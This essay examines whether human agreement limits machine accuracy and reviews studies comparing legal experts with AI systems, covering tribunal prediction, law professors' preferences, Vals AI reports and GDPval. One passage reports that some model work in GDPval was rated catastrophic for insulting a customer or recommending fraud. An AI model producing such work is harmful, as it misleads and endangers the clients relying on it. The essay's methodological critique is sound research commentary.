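Researchers in language processing have often treated agreement between people as the upper limit for a model. On this view, if people agree on the right answer no more than 75% of the time, a computer can't be expected to do better. Boguslav and Cohen (2017), in *Inter-Annotator Agreement and the Upper Limit on Machine Performance*, looked for the origin of this claim. They found six papers that stated it explicitly, some by leading researchers, but none cited a source. A professional literature search service couldn't find one either.

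They then looked for counterexamples and found 20 systems, in six papers, that scored higher than the level of agreement between people. Median human agreement was 0.75, and the systems' median performance was 0.836. One of the papers was on detecting deception in material from real trials, a task on which people do only slightly better than chance.

Some of these counterexamples are weaker than they look, because researchers usually compare a system's F-score with the people's kappa. Kappa, unlike an F-score, subtracts the agreement expected by chance. If two people choose between two equally common labels and agree 60% of the time, their kappa is 0.20, and a system could easily appear to beat them with an F-score of 0.60. Boguslav and Cohen explain that the two measures coincide when chance agreement is close to zero, as it is when people mark phrases in a long text. Chance agreement is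 not close to zero when people choose between two labels, such as "wins" and "loses".

Boguslav and Cohen also argue that the 20 results are not just noise, because systems did better on tasks where people agreed more (a rank correlation of 0.81). This is weak support because a system had to score above the agreement figure to be counted, and that selection alone would produce some correlation.

Richie, Grover and Tsui (2022), in *Inter-annotator agreement is not the ceiling of machine learning performance*, avoided the mismatch by using the same measure for the model and the people. They simulated two people who label cases at random according to the odds, much like the expert in the example above. They trained a simple model on 1,000 of these labels, tested it on 100 new cases, and repeated this 100 times. The model's average F-score against each person's labels was 0.67, while the two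 people scored 0.58 against each other. The corresponding kappas were 0.35 and 0.16. The model did better because it always chose the likelier label, while the simulated people sometimes chose the other one.

In a second experiment, the simulated people also used a piece of information that the model never received. When that information mattered enough, the model's score fell below their level of agreement. The legal equivalent would be a model that had never learned to check whether a claim was filed in time.

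These results also apply to courts if judges are treated as the people who label cases. Suppose that judges uphold a certain kind of claim 80% of the time, and that each judge's ruling is otherwise unpredictable. Two judges will then agree in 68% of such cases, but a model trained on many rulings can match either judge in 80%. The model would predict a judge's ruling more accurately than a colleague's own ruling on the same case would.

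The tribunal experts matched the tribunal's decision in 69% of cases but matched each other in only about 65%, so the rate of agreement between experts is not an upper limit on accuracy.

Agreement is still useful as a rough guide to difficulty. In Richie and colleagues' first experiment, the model tended to score higher in the runs where the two people happened to agree more (a correlation of 0.48). The *SemClinBr* paper, which presents a collection of annotated clinical notes in Portuguese, quotes an earlier paper that describes agreement as "an indication of how hard a recognition task is" and not as an upper bound.

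High agreement doesn't guarantee accuracy either. *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025) tested three models on real disputes that had divided the judges. GPT-4o sided with the winning party 53.9% of the time, Claude 3.5 52.9% and Gemini 1.5 46.4%. Each pair of models agreed with each other more often than either agreed with the court. The paper suggests that the five-paragraph summaries the models read may have favoured one side, or that the models had similar training. Two lawyers who read the same slanted summary could make the same mistake. The disputes were chosen for being hard and the models are now old, so these scores are weak evidence of how current models would do on ordinary cases.

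### Passing the experts without better legal reasoning

Some models with no understanding of law have predicted outcomes better than legal experts. Watson and colleagues, for example, gave two employment law specialists the same short summaries and claim descriptions as their models. One of the best models counted three-word phrases and learned how strongly each was associated with a win, a loss or another outcome.

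| Predictor | Macro-F1 |
|---|---|
| Experts | About 0.51 |
| DeepSeek, no solved examples | 0.47 |
| DeepSeek, five solved examples | 0.54 |
| Phrase model, 200 suspect phrases only | 0.561 |
| Phrase model, trained without the 200 phrases | 0.616 |
| Phrase model, all phrases | 0.623 |

(Watson and colleagues write that every model beat the experts, but by their own figures DeepSeek without examples did not.)

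Wording clues explain part of this. Watson and colleagues used DeepSeek to search the model's 5,000 phrases for any that might give away the outcome, such as "claimant failed to", and it picked out 200. A model given only these 200 phrases still beat the experts. The experts could see the same phrases, and at least one expert flagged a leak in 289 of the 1,128 test claims. But the model had learned from 32,030 labelled claims how strongly each phrase predicted the outcome.

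Some of the 200 phrases are probably not leaks. For example, "unauthorised deduction from" is also how lawyers describe a common claim about unpaid wages, and giving a model the type of claim before it predicts the outcome is fair. When a law professor and a PhD candidate checked 30 phrases, they agreed on 73%, and DeepSeek's choices matched the professor's on only 53%. The 0.561 therefore probably reflects a mixture of leaks and legitimate information.

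Removing the 200 phrases before training lowered the score by less than a point, to 0.616, so the model's lead over the experts didn't depend on them. Other clues may have remained because the check was unreliable, but the small drop suggests that much of the lead didn't come from such clues.

Base rates are a likely source of the gap. A model trained on thousands of claims learns how often each kind succeeds, which the experts had to estimate from memory. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* gives good evidence that this knowledge is useful. Its model forecasts whether US civil lawsuits will end in a win, a loss or a settlement, and the model's five most important inputs all record how often plaintiffs won the most similar earlier cases. Lawyers also compare new cases with ones they have handled, so this is a real forecasting skill, even though it doesn't require working out how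 the law applies. Researchers could give the experts a table of success rates by type of claim and see how much of the gap disappears.

The choice of measure may also have exaggerated how far the experts fell short. Macro-F1 gives each of the three labels equal weight, although only about 12% of claims in the dataset are "other". The two experts in the earlier tribunal study never identified an "other" case correctly. With full and partial wins merged, their macro-F1 works out at only 0.54, although they got 81% of cases right. The 0.51 in the newer study could likewise come from experts who predicted wins and losses well but did badly on "other". Phrases like "sought to amend", which suggest that a case is at a procedural stage, would help a trained model most on that label. Watson and colleagues have released the experts' predictions, so other researchers can check this.

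Judges' habits seem to matter less. Sójka and colleagues fine-tuned Gemma-4 on tribunal cases with and without the judge's name in the prompt. The name raised the weighted F-score only from 0.723 to 0.729, though a smaller model gained about two points. *Limits of Predictability* also found that information about judges and law firms added little once the model had the court record and the outcomes of similar cases.

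Even these small gains may come from facts about the case rather than from a judge's leniency or strictness. Sójka and colleagues found that their smaller model grouped judges partly by type of ruling, separating those who often issued default judgments from those who mostly decided on the merits. A judge's name can therefore suggest that the employer never responded, which the summary may have left out.

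A model that has memorised an outcome can score above any limit calculated from the summary. Watson and colleagues warn that DeepSeek's training data may have included some of the test decisions. The phrase model could not have memorised those decisions, because it learned only from the study's own training claims, and the researchers kept all claims from the same judgment on the same side of the split between training and test data.

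### Newer models on decided cases

Sójka and colleagues' strongest version of Gemma-4 reached a weighted F-score of 0.756, which is the best evidence that the tribunal experts' score was not an upper limit. The table compares the model's results for each label with those of the 2024 experts.

| Outcome | Experts' F-score (2024) | Gemma-4's F-score (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| Claimant wins | 0.708 | 0.814 |
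| Claimant loses | 0.802 | 0.818 |
| Claimant partly wins | 0.391 | 0.566 |
| Other | 0 | 0.411 |

The model was barely ahead of the experts on cases the claimant lost and well ahead on all other outcomes. Claimants lost 44% of the cases in the new test set and 45% in the old one, so an easier mix of outcomes doesn't explain the model's lead. The judge's name doesn't explain it either, because ordinary fine-tuning without the name gave 0.723, compared with the experts' 0.672.

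The test labels may have inflated the model's score, though. Xie and colleagues marked their experts against hand-assigned labels, but most of the labels in the newer test set probably came from GPT-4-turbo, which also labelled the training cases. GPT-4 got about 9% of labels wrong in an earlier check, and a model trained on such labels can learn to repeat the errors and be marked correct for them. This could account for much of the model's lead. Fine-tuned models probably do outperform these two experts, but proving it would require testing the models on the hand-labelled cases the experts were given.

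Gemma-4, a fairly small model with 26 billion parameters, scored 0.617 without any fine-tuning. That is higher than GPT-4-turbo's 0.551 on the older test set but below the experts. DeepSeek's scores in Watson and colleagues' study may understate what it can do, because the prompt told it to return only a label, with no room to work through the case.

In India, experts still score higher than a language model, but only a weak model has been compared with them. *Vichara* tested GPT-4o mini, a small model from 2024, on the 56 Supreme Court judgments that Malik and colleagues' experts had read. Its system breaks each judgment into separate decisions, picks out those made by the Supreme Court itself, and compares them with what the appellant wanted. Even with this help, the model's F-score was 0.803, while the experts had matched 94% of the outcomes. Since the task mostly involves following the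 court's argument, a leading model from late 2026 would probably do much better.

No published study appears to compare the leading general-purpose models of late 2026 with legal experts on the same decided cases. It is therefore unknown whether the tribunal experts' 15-point lead in accuracy over GPT-4-turbo would hold against current models. The decisions in the old test set date from 2011 to 2023 and are public, so current models may have seen many of them in training. A convincing comparison would need recent decisions and new expert predictions.

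### Estimating the limit

An expert score near 100% is close to the upper limit. The Indian experts scored 94%, so even a perfect reader of those judgments could score at most six points higher. An expert score of 69% leaves much more room, but other evidence is needed to show whether a better predictor could score higher.

Researchers could test this by having lawyers predict the same cases twice, once quickly and once after an hour's work on each. If the scores are the same, the lawyers probably got what they could from the summaries the first time.

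Another test is to enlarge the panel. The accuracy of a majority vote should rise as lawyers join and then level off, and the level it reaches is a better estimate of the limit than any one lawyer's score. This estimate can still be too low if most lawyers overlook the same clue. Adding a trained model's predictions to the vote would help find such clues. If large panels, unhurried experts and well-trained models all levelled off at about the same accuracy, that accuracy would be a fair estimate of the limit.

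All of these methods estimate the limit from below, by looking for better predictors. Near-identical cases can also show how high it could be. If claimants win a share p of cases with certain facts, two such cases end the same way with probability p² + (1 − p)². Let M be the share of matched pairs in a sample that end the same way. With two possible outcomes, the limit must then satisfy

M ≤ upper limit ≤ (1 + √(2M − 1)) ÷ 2

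If 68% of pairs match, the limit is between 68% and 80%. It is 80% if every case is equally uncertain, as in the earlier example with p at 0.8, and 68% if some cases are certain and the rest are coin flips.

Klerman and Spamann's experiment with federal judges allows a rough calculation of this kind because several judges decided each version of the same case. About 55% of pairs of judges who read the same South Dakota papers agreed, which puts the limit for predicting those rulings between 55% and 66%. Counting how often judges sided with the majority gives 69% (33 of 48), which is too high because it uses the same rulings to find the majority and to score it. All these figures are uncertain because there were only 48 judges.

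Estimating this limit from real court records is harder because no two disputes are quite the same. If researchers match cases too loosely, some pairs will differ in a fact that decided the outcome, and the estimated limit will be too low. Pairing co-workers who sued the same employer can make the estimate too high, because one judge may have decided both claims together. The best pairs would have almost identical summaries but different employers and judges.

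*Limits of Predictability* uses similar cases on a large scale, though to make forecasts rather than to calculate a limit. For each document filed in a lawsuit, it finds the 10, 50 and 1,000 most similar resolved cases and uses their outcomes, along with other information, to forecast how the lawsuit will end. The forecasts were right 61% of the time, compared with 45% for always predicting a settlement. When the model gave a win or a loss more than a 90% chance, it was right at least 95% of the time, but it did so for only about one document in twenty.

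The study does not establish that 61% is roughly the limit for such lawsuits. Adding detailed information about the facts, similar cases, judges and law firms raised accuracy by only three points, and not at all for the hardest cases, but the study defined the hardest cases as those about which the fully informed model was least certain. If the extra information had cleared up a difficult case, the model would have become more confident and the case would have moved to an easier group, so the hardest group consists largely of cases that this information could not clear up. According to the paper, its data can't show whether those cases are uncertain because the law leaves them open or because the parties know something that is not in the record.

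## Comparing experts and models when there is no court outcome to check

Most legal work never produces a court ruling to check answers against. For example, a client may ask whether a contract can be ended early, a partner may want a clause redrafted, or a student may ask why courts rarely award punitive damages for breach of contract. To compare lawyers with a model on such tasks, researchers need experts to write their own answers, decide what a good answer contains and grade the results. The same experts often do more than one of these jobs.

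Researchers can check an expert's prediction of a tribunal's decision against the decision itself. Advice and drafting have no such outcome, so they have to be graded by other lawyers, who disagree. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, cites a study in which 17 US law professors graded the same essays without a marking scheme. The intraclass correlation between one professor's grades and the others' was 0.58, where 1 means complete consistency.

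Researchers mostly grade answers in one of two ways. In blind pairwise grading, a grader reads two unlabelled answers to the same question and picks the better one. In the other method, the grader marks each answer separately against a written list of criteria.

### Sixteen contracts professors

A team led by Julian Nyarko at Stanford Law School used pairwise grading to compare professors with AI (Salinas, Frieders and colleagues, 2026, *Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers*). The team invited all 60 professors who had recently taught first-year contract law from a particular casebook, and 16 took part. Professors from the 14 top-ranked law schools made up 38% of the participants, compared with 22% of those invited.

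Each professor submitted eight questions of the kind students ask after class, and the researchers selected 40. Ten were about particular cases or statutes, ten about doctrine, ten about hypothetical cases and ten about policy. In one hypothetical, someone offers $10,000 to the winner of a swimming race to Alcatraz, then revokes the offer through a bullhorn when the swimmers are halfway there, and the question is whether the winner can still claim the prize.

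The professors each answered ten questions that colleagues had written. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and NotebookLM each answered all 40, and NotebookLM could draw on the casebook. The professors then judged 2,918 pairs of answers, never including their own. For each pair, they chose the answer they would rather give a student and could not declare a tie. They could also flag either answer as harmful to learning. Some pairs compared the two AI systems, but the win rates below cover only pairs with one human and one AI answer.

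| Source of answers | Win rate | Rate of harmful flags |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 75.9% | 3.4% |
| NotebookLM | 74.8% | 3.6% |
| Professors, average | 24.7% | 12.1% |
| Professors, lowest to highest | 3.0% to 51.2% | 1.0% to 39.8% |

The AI systems together won 75% of the time. Each of the 16 professors preferred the AI answer in at least 56% of human–AI pairs. Gemini's win rate varied little by question type, from 74% on hypothetical cases to 77% on cases and statutes.

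The full label on the harm button was "Low Quality: Harms student learning". It measured teaching quality, so the professors' 12% harm rate doesn't show how often their answers would have damaged a client. One professor's 39.8% rate also raises the average. Without that professor, the average would be about 10% if each professor counts equally, still almost three times the AI rate.

### Three minutes and ninety words

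The researchers asked the professors to spend no more than three minutes writing each answer and to avoid research. Writing 90 words in that time means writing 30 words a minute, which leaves little time to think. The result therefore applies to professors' off-the-cuff answers to a student, and doesn't show that AI would beat a professor who had an hour and access to a library. Microsoft's diagnosis study had a similar limitation, because it did not test physicians with their usual tools.

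The professors' unfamiliarity with some topics explains little of the result. They said only 14 of their 153 answers covered a topic they don't teach or required research, and excluding those answers barely changed the win rates.

The researchers tried to match the lengths of the human and AI answers. They measured the sample answers that professors had submitted with their questions, then told the AI systems to write 50 to 108 words, ideally about 90, and up to 155 if a question needed it. The 50 and 108 were the lower and upper quartiles of the professors' sample answers, so a quarter of those answers were shorter than the AI's minimum. If the answers written later under the three-minute limit were similar in length, many human answers were much shorter than the AI answers they were compared with. Salinas and colleagues don't give the average lengths of the answers the judges read.

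Length was the strongest predictor among seven features of the text in the researchers' statistical model of the judges' choices. An answer one standard deviation longer than its rival, but otherwise similar, would win about 65% of the time. To win 75% of the time through length alone, the AI answers would have to be about 1.8 standard deviations longer, which is unlikely given the targets. Length therefore probably explains part of the AI's lead but not most of it.

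The other features included structure, readability and confidence of tone, but all seven together still predicted fewer AI wins than the judges awarded. Salinas and colleagues infer that content explains some of the difference. That is plausible, but the features are based on counts of things like words and question marks, so they could miss a smooth style that readers notice at once.

Style could also have revealed which answers came from AI. The researchers standardised the formatting but left in phrases such as "great question", because professors used them too. They had told the judges that the study compared professors with language models, and warned them that such phrases were unreliable clues. They don't report asking the judges to guess who wrote each answer, which would have been a simple test of whether the grading was blind. Recognising AI answers would have inflated the AI's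 score only if the judges favoured AI, since prejudice against it would have lowered the score. The paper has 16 authors from 14 law schools outside Stanford, the same numbers as the participants and their schools. The judges were therefore probably co-authors, though that gave them no obvious reason to favour AI.

Speed is a more serious concern. In the researchers' own trials, each comparison took about 45 seconds, and reading two 90-word answers takes most of that. The judges knew first-year contract law well and saw all the pairs for one question together, so they could probably spot a wrong rule, but they had no time to check whether a case held what an answer claimed.

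### A shared standard, or a shared preference

Sarath Sanga, a Yale professor and co-author, explains in Stanford Law School's *AI Outperforms Law Professors in Stanford Law Study* why the researchers relied on preferences: "Two opposing arguments can both be good." That is true of many legal questions, but the professors who wrote the questions for this study labelled 24 of the 40 as having a clear answer. Checking the responses to those 24 for correctness would have shown whether the preferred answers were also correct.

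Salinas and colleagues argue that the judges applied a shared professional standard because they agreed more often than a minimum rate. For each pair of answers, this minimum is |1 − 2p|, where p is the share of judges who chose the AI answer. But agreement can never fall below this number. Suppose ten judges choose by flipping coins, without reading the answers, and split five to five. Two judges picked at random would agree 44% of the time. The minimum is zero, so by this test they would share a professional standard.

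A better comparison is with judges who each choose Gemini 76% of the time but are otherwise unpredictable. Two such judges would agree about 64% of the time (0.76² + 0.24²). The professors agreed about 65% of the time on doctrine and hypothetical cases, 68% on cases and statutes, and 77% on policy. Only the policy figure is well above what a general preference for Gemini's answers would produce. The paper's better evidence for a shared standard is that judges were more likely to pick a professor's answer if the other judges had also rated it highly.

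Even when experts really do share a standard, a professor with an unusual but valuable account of a doctrine would tend to lose comparisons judged by it. Wally Boston, in *The Uncomfortable Lesson of “Law Professors Prefer AI Over Peer Answers”*, worries that a model which captures the middle of the profession's views could make legal teaching more uniform.

The answer a professor prefers may also not be the one that teaches a student the most. *StudentBench* (2026) measured learning directly and found that AI and human tutoring produced equivalent gains on the GRE, a US test for admission to graduate school. The subject and format were different, so this doesn't contradict the Stanford result, but a large lead in expert preference doesn't necessarily mean a large lead in learning. Salinas and colleagues say that they didn't measure learning and call for trials that do.

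### What a win rate leaves out

Pairwise grading also works for much longer pieces of work. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025), an OpenAI study, collected tasks from experienced professionals in 44 occupations, including law. For each task, an expert had produced a document, spreadsheet or other product, typically in several hours. Other experts in the same occupation then compared that product with a model's, without being told which was which. Each comparison took them over an hour on average, against 45 seconds in the Stanford study.

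Claude Opus 4.1 did best on GDPval, with 47.6% of its work rated as good as the expert's or better. This measure counts ties in the model's favour, so parity is above 50%. If two equally good workers tie 10% of the time, for example, each scores 55%. The Stanford study allowed no ties, so parity there was 50%. The GDPval figure is also more than a year old, and several generations of models have since replaced those it covers, so it is a poor guide to how today's models compare with professionals.

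The graders agreed with each other 71% of the time, counting a tie against a win as half an agreement. They would have agreed 50% of the time if they had chosen at random between the two products. When other experts re-examined work by GPT-5 that had lost to a human's, they judged GPT-5's version better in 23% of their ratings. A single comparison is therefore weak evidence about one piece of work, although the errors partly cancel over hundreds of tasks.

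A win rate doesn't measure how much worse the losing work was, because it counts a missing footnote and advice to commit fraud equally as one loss. In the same check, the most common rating for GPT-5's losing work was acceptable but worse than the expert's. About 29% of the ratings were "bad" or "catastrophic", and about 3% were "catastrophic", such as for work that insulted a customer or recommended fraud. A model that often loses by a little may be much more useful to a law firm than one whose rare losses are disastrous.

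Keeping the graders blind was difficult here too. Patwardhan and colleagues removed model names from files but left the content unchanged. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude tended to write in the first person, and Grok sometimes referred to itself as Grok.

The models also received more help than a new employee might, since the instructions usually set out the whole task. When the researchers cut the instructions to an average of 42% of their original length, GPT-5 did worse because it struggled to work out the missing context. Lawyers often have to find out what a client needs before they can start, and this kind of test mostly leaves out that step.

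### Marking against written criteria

A list of criteria can show what each answer got right, which a preference between answers can't. Vals AI, a US company that evaluates AI systems, used such lists in two studies of legal products in 2025.

Law firms supplied over 500 examples of everyday work for the first, Vals AI's *Vals Legal AI Report*, published in February. They wrote an ideal response to each and specified what a correct one had to contain. A legal services company, Cognia Law, then found "average" independent lawyers to do the same tasks. The lawyers had the same instructions and documents as the AI products, with some documents hundreds of pages long, and two weeks to respond without generative AI. They believed the work came from an ordinary client, which is a strength of the study because people may work differently when they know they are competing with a machine.

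The table gives the percentage scores. The averages for the AI products are calculated from the individual scores.

| Task | Lawyers | Average AI product | Best AI product | AI products tested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extracting text from documents | 71.1 | 70.4 | 75.1 | 4 |
| Answering questions about a document | 70.1 | 82.8 | 94.8 | 4 |
| Summarising documents | 50.3 | 67.7 | 77.2 | 4 |
| Analysing court transcripts | 53.7 | 71.3 | 77.8 | 2 |
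| Building chronologies | 80.2 | 75.0 | 80.2 | 3 |
| Redlining (amending and reviewing contracts) | 79.7 | 56.5 | 59.4 | 2 |
| Research in US company filings | 70.1 | 55.2 | 55.2 | 1 |

(For redlining, Vals AI gives the legal AI product Harvey 65.0 in its table and 59.4 in its text. The task had 69 pass-or-fail checks, and 59.4% is 41 of them, while 65.0% doesn't correspond to a whole number, so 59.4 is probably right.)

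On text extraction, the best AI product scored four points higher than the lawyers, while the average product scored slightly lower. Vals AI counts this as a task where AI surpassed the lawyers, but the four-point lead could easily be due to chance. The error margins Vals AI reports match one standard error, so 95% margins would be about twice as wide. The AI lead on document questions and the lawyers' lead on redlining are too large to explain by chance.

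The lawyers lost many marks by being brief. One question asked whether a contract could be terminated for cause or breach. The lawyers correctly answered that it could but, unlike all the AI products, didn't mention that in some circumstances the other side first had time to fix the problem. A client about to terminate would want to know this, so those lost marks are fair. But the lawyers didn't know how much detail the marking scheme required, and when answers are marked against a checklist of required points, extra material can gain marks and rarely loses them. Vals AI found that longer responses generally scored higher.

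In this first study, a language model decided whether each response passed each check. This made the marking practical, since Vals AI estimated that one person would have needed more than 400 hours. It may also have introduced another bias towards length, because *SoK* reports that model judges tend to favour long answers.

How well model judges match human ones seems to depend on the task and the model. In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), GPT-4o marked models' answers to a Polish legal qualifying exam and gave much higher scores than the human examining committee. In the Stanford study, by contrast, Meta's Llama-4 Maverick agreed with the majority of the professors about as often as the most representative professor did. Salinas and colleagues then used it to compare newer models, and it ranked Claude Opus 4.7 first and every AI system above the average professor.

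### Legal research with human graders

Vals AI had people mark the answers in its second study, the October 2025 *VLAIR* report on legal research. A US law firm supplied lawyers who had research experience. They had two weeks to answer about 200 questions and could use any research tool that didn't rely on generative AI. Three specialised legal products and ChatGPT received the same questions.

At least two lawyers or law librarians marked each response without knowing its source. Half the score was for accuracy, 40% for citing relevant and valid sources, and 10% for being clear and ready to share. The AI products scored between 74% and 78% overall, and the lawyers scored 69%.

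Two of the published examples show how much these scores depend on the question. One was about a "sponsor" who sells through an unlicensed broker in California. The lawyers recognised that it concerned the sale of securities and scored 100%. The AI products, some of which answered as if it were about real estate, scored between 3% and 80%. The other was about whether the Federal Trade Commission has jurisdiction over nonprofit organisations. The lawyers scored 18% because they cited one weak case and didn't explain the exceptions, while the AI products scored between 80% and 100%.

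Some of Vals AI's summary figures are hard to reconcile. It reports that the AI products beat the lawyers on 75% of questions, by an average of 31 points, and that where the lawyers won, their average lead was 9 points. If these figures describe the same scores, the overall AI lead should be at least 0.75 × 31 − 0.25 × 9, or 21 points. The published lead is between 5 and 9 points. Vals AI doesn't explain the difference, so the claim that AI can "far exceed" lawyers where it does best needs more support.

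The published products may also be a favourable sample, because Vals AI lets companies withdraw before publication, whereas the lawyers' scores stayed in. According to Artificial Lawyer's *Vals Legal AI Research Eval* (2025), at least one major vendor took part in the research study and then kept its results private. In the first study, LexisNexis withdrew from several tasks, and Harvey withdrew from research in company filings. If companies tend to withdraw products that do badly, the remaining ones will look better than the market as a whole.

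An alternative is to give a model an exam that people already take. For *Bye-bye, Bluebook?* (2025), five US law reviews marked OpenAI's o3 on the citation exam they set for student applicants. They used their usual marking scheme and, where feasible, marked it blind among the students' papers. Researchers can then compare the model with people who were trying hard to do well, using a marking scheme that nobody designed around AI. However, such exams mostly test students, and on a narrow skill.

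### LegalBench and the missing lawyer score

Some legal tests use questions with fixed answers, so they don't need graders. LegalBench, which legal scholars and computer scientists built, contains 162 mostly short tasks, such as deciding whether evidence is hearsay. In October 2026, the top models scored about 88.6%.

LegalBench doesn't appear to have a lawyer score for the whole collection, so the 88.6% score is difficult to interpret. Experienced lawyers might score 95%, well ahead of the models, or they might score only 80%, because the tasks cover many specialised areas and some of the official answers are debatable. The 78% that the best product scored on legal research is lower but more informative, because lawyers scored 69% on the same questions. LegalBench still works well for comparing models with each other.

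### The average expert or the best one

The Stanford result depends on whether AI answers are compared with the average professor or the best one, even though the answers and judges are the same. AI answers beat the average professor three times out of four, but only tied with the best professor, who won 51% of comparisons with them.

The best expert's score also tends to rise with the number of people tested. Suppose that experts' scores on a task follow a bell curve with an average of 60 and a standard deviation of 10. The best of two experts will score 65.6 on average, the best of three 68.5 and the best of sixteen 77.7. A model that scores 67 beats the average expert and would usually beat the best of two, but not the typical best of three. A study can therefore make its human baseline harder to beat just by recruiting more people.

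*TasteVal* sets a demanding standard of this kind by using the best human attempt at each task as its baseline. At least two of its 24 experts, and three on average, attempted each of the eight AI research tasks. Experts and models designed the experiments, and the same coding agent carried them out for everyone. A program scored the results, so nobody had to judge which attempt was better. Each model's result was an average over six runs.

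Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 still beat the best expert, needing less than half as much computing time to reach the same score (a ratio of 2.3, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37). Its lead over the average expert would be larger. Claude Fable 5.1 had a ratio of 1.68 on the seven tasks it attempted, but its interval ran from 0.76 to 3.81, so it is unclear whether it beat the best expert. These intervals account for chance in the choice of tasks and in the model's runs, but not in the choice of experts. With about three people per task, one more very good researcher could have raised the baseline noticeably.

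The four studies combine human and AI results in different ways.

| Study | Human result | AI result | Who graded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salinas and colleagues | Average of 16 professors, and each one separately | Each of two systems | The same professors |
| Vals AI, first report | Overall score for "average" lawyers | Each product, with the best highlighted | A language model |
| Patwardhan and colleagues | One expert's work per task | Three attempts per task | Other experts |
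| *TasteVal* | Best attempt on each task | Average of six runs | A scoring program |

The first Vals report favours AI by comparing the best of up to four products with ordinary lawyers. *TasteVal* favours humans. GDPval is in between because it accepted fewer than 10% of the professionals who applied, but compared models with only one expert's work on each task.

Whether to compare a model with the average expert or the best one depends on whom the model would replace. A student who can't get to office hours would otherwise ask whichever professor teaches the course, so the average professor is the relevant comparison. A company with a billion-dollar dispute can hire one of the best lawyers in the country, so it learns little from a comparison with the average lawyer. Anyone who claims that a model surpasses the legal profession also needs to compare it with the best lawyers, working with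 their usual time and tools.

Researchers who use the best expert as the reference ceiling should check that this person's score isn't just luck. They could pick the top scorer on half the questions and use only that person's score on the other half. The Stanford professors wrote about ten answers each, so each half would have contained about five, too few to separate skill from luck reliably.
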